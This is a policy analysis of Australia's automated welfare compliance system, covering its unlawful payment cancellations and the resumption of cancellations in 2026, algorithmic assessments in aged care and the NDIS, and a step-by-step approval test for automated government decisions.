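The software also cancelled 45 people's payments after the pause, under a different power that DEWR did not suspend until September 2024. The figure of 1,009 in Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* includes both groups.

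Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that roughly 310,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. The Ombudsman has made no comparable finding. The gap is too large to come from counting the same cancellations differently, so the estimate must rest on a broader view of which decisions were unlawful.

Apart from the 964 cases, the system kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long, an error that DEWR's computer staff had found in 2020. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of the system and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. It also found that the software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. The review compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which relied on a high level of automation, according to InnovationAus'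 *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

### The return of cancellations in October 2026

DEWR resumed two of the paused powers on 26 October 2026, according to its *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*. It can again suspend people's payments for refusing suitable work, and it can cancel the payment of someone who has been suspended and does not contact employment services within four weeks. The power to cancel for persistent failures, under which the 964 people lost their payments, is due to return in early 2027.

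In August, DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, argued for resuming because DEWR has a responsibility to run the system that parliament enacted (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). He promised to restart each power only after satisfying himself that the software and the decisions complied with the law, and made the October date depend on testing, software changes and better guidance for staff. The government has also committed to human involvement in key decisions and to the proper use of discretion where the law requires it.

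Five advocacy groups that sit on DEWR's reference group for the framework opposed the restart. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they argue that DEWR has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions. They also report that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties, and they want the government to abolish the whole framework. The centre later objected in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) that the resumed cancellations can happen without human oversight.

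DEWR has a good reply to part of this, since the Ombudsman's finding about the missing discretion concerned the power to cancel payments for persistent failures, which is still paused. But the software wrongly cancelled 45 people's payments after the first pause under the power to cancel for failing to reconnect, which also affects far more people. The advocacy groups count more than 80,000 cancellations in the year before the pause. Very few of these can have been for persistent failures, because the power to cancel for those affected only 964 people in over two years.

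At 80,000 cancellations a year, an error rate of 1 percent would harm 800 people. If DEWR checked 300 randomly chosen cases against the law and found no errors, it could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. It would need about 3,000 cases without an error to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent, or 80 people a year. DEWR could answer much of the critics' complaint by publishing how many cases it tested, how it chose them and who checked them.

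The restart also came without a protection that parliament had required. The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also obliged DEWR's head to create a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and human rights for employment services. DEWR had a draft in 2022 and 2023, but put it off after the Royal Commission so that it would match the government's planned rules for all automated decisions, which never came. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and is still considering the replies, more than four and a half years after the act. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have made the framework and revised it later if necessary.

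People who lost payments can now claim compensation. According to ACOSS, DEWR began sending invitations in October, after the Ombudsman found the earlier approach to putting things right unfair. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, also recommended closer oversight of decisions by the private employment companies. DEWR already knows who the 964 people are and when the system cancelled their payments, so it could repay the lost weeks without waiting for claims. It would need information from them only about further losses, such as an eviction.

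### Assessment tools for aged care and disability

Chaney told parliament that for most of a year, an algorithm in Australia's aged care system made the final decision on how much support an older person received at home, and assessors could not override a result they believed was wrong (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). Patricia Sparrow, the head of the Council on the Ageing, also said the algorithm set funding without human oversight.

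After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to a change. According to Chaney, staff can now correct a result only if it is "clearly incorrect". That would help someone whose form contained an obvious mistake, but it may not help someone who answered accurately and whose needs do not fit the tool, because experienced assessors could reasonably disagree about how much support that person needs. An approver should ask for the exact wording of the power to correct results and test it on several borderline cases.

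The dispute over disability support concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent disabilities. According to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), Parliament passed a bill on the scheme in August 2026 amid government denials about automation. Chaney says the government is introducing automated tools to determine who is eligible and how much support they get. The newsletter abilityNEWS reports plans to test more than 10,000 assessments before the new planning system begins.

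That is a large sample, but its value depends on what the testers compare the results with. If they only check that the software applies its scoring rules correctly, they will repeat DEWR's mistake. They would learn more by having experienced assessors judge a few hundred of the same people, chosen at random, without seeing the tool's results, and then studying the cases where the assessors and the tool differed most.

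Whether a tribunal can correct such a tool depends on the wording of each law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) advises people preparing legislation to consider whether a decision that an official substitutes for a computer's can go to merits review, in which a tribunal decides the case afresh. This suggests that such review is not always available. Speeches by ministers and critics cannot establish whether it is available for aged care or the NDIS.

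An approver should ask whether the tribunal can set a different amount of support itself. If it can only send the case back to be reassessed with the same tool, a person may win an appeal and get the same result again. The tribunal also needs the power to question whether the score is correct, because a member who must accept it is in much the same position as a Dutch judge under the all-or-nothing rule.

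### An approval test

The test below follows the order in which the work is done. The last column covers general rules as of late 2026, and the law on a particular benefit may require more.

| Step | Evidence the approver needs | Do current rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An independent legal opinion with the instructions given to the lawyer, and a list that matches every software rule to a provision and marks each "may" | Partly: Australian cabinet proposals must state whether the law has to change |
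| Calculation | At least 300 random cases recalculated by hand from original records | The AI Act will require accuracy from high-risk AI; Australia has only guidance |
| Proof | Results for cases with one document missing, and for people who never reply | Dutch law requires proportionality but not this test |
| Review | Recent or trial cases in which staff changed the result, and their detection rate for planted errors | EU law requires safeguards for many automated decisions; Australia has no general rule |
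| Appeal | The provision that lets a tribunal substitute its own result, and a plan to apply rulings to everyone affected | Rights of appeal vary; neither country has a clear duty to extend rulings |
| Halt | Written limits, and a named official who can stop the system and has no savings target | The AI Act will require users to suspend high-risk AI that proves dangerous |
| Reversal | A rehearsal in which staff find every case that used one rule, recalculate it and work out the refunds | No general duty to rehearse |

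Robodebt would have failed the test at the first step because DSS had advice that averaging might not be lawful. The all-or-nothing rule might have passed that step, since lawyers considered it arguable, but it would have failed on proof as soon as someone entered a case with €115.44 missing.

If evidence is missing for one step, the approver can still allow the parts of the system that do not depend on that step. For example, an agency without a working review process could use software to find mismatches and close harmless cases, while staff decide whether anyone owes money. The approver should put these limits in writing, because managers under pressure to meet a savings target may otherwise treat a partial approval as permission for the whole system.

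The agency should repeat the test whenever the law or the software changes. For the framework's 2022 amendment, this would have meant searching one list for the provision that had changed from "must" to "may", then checking how the software handled it.
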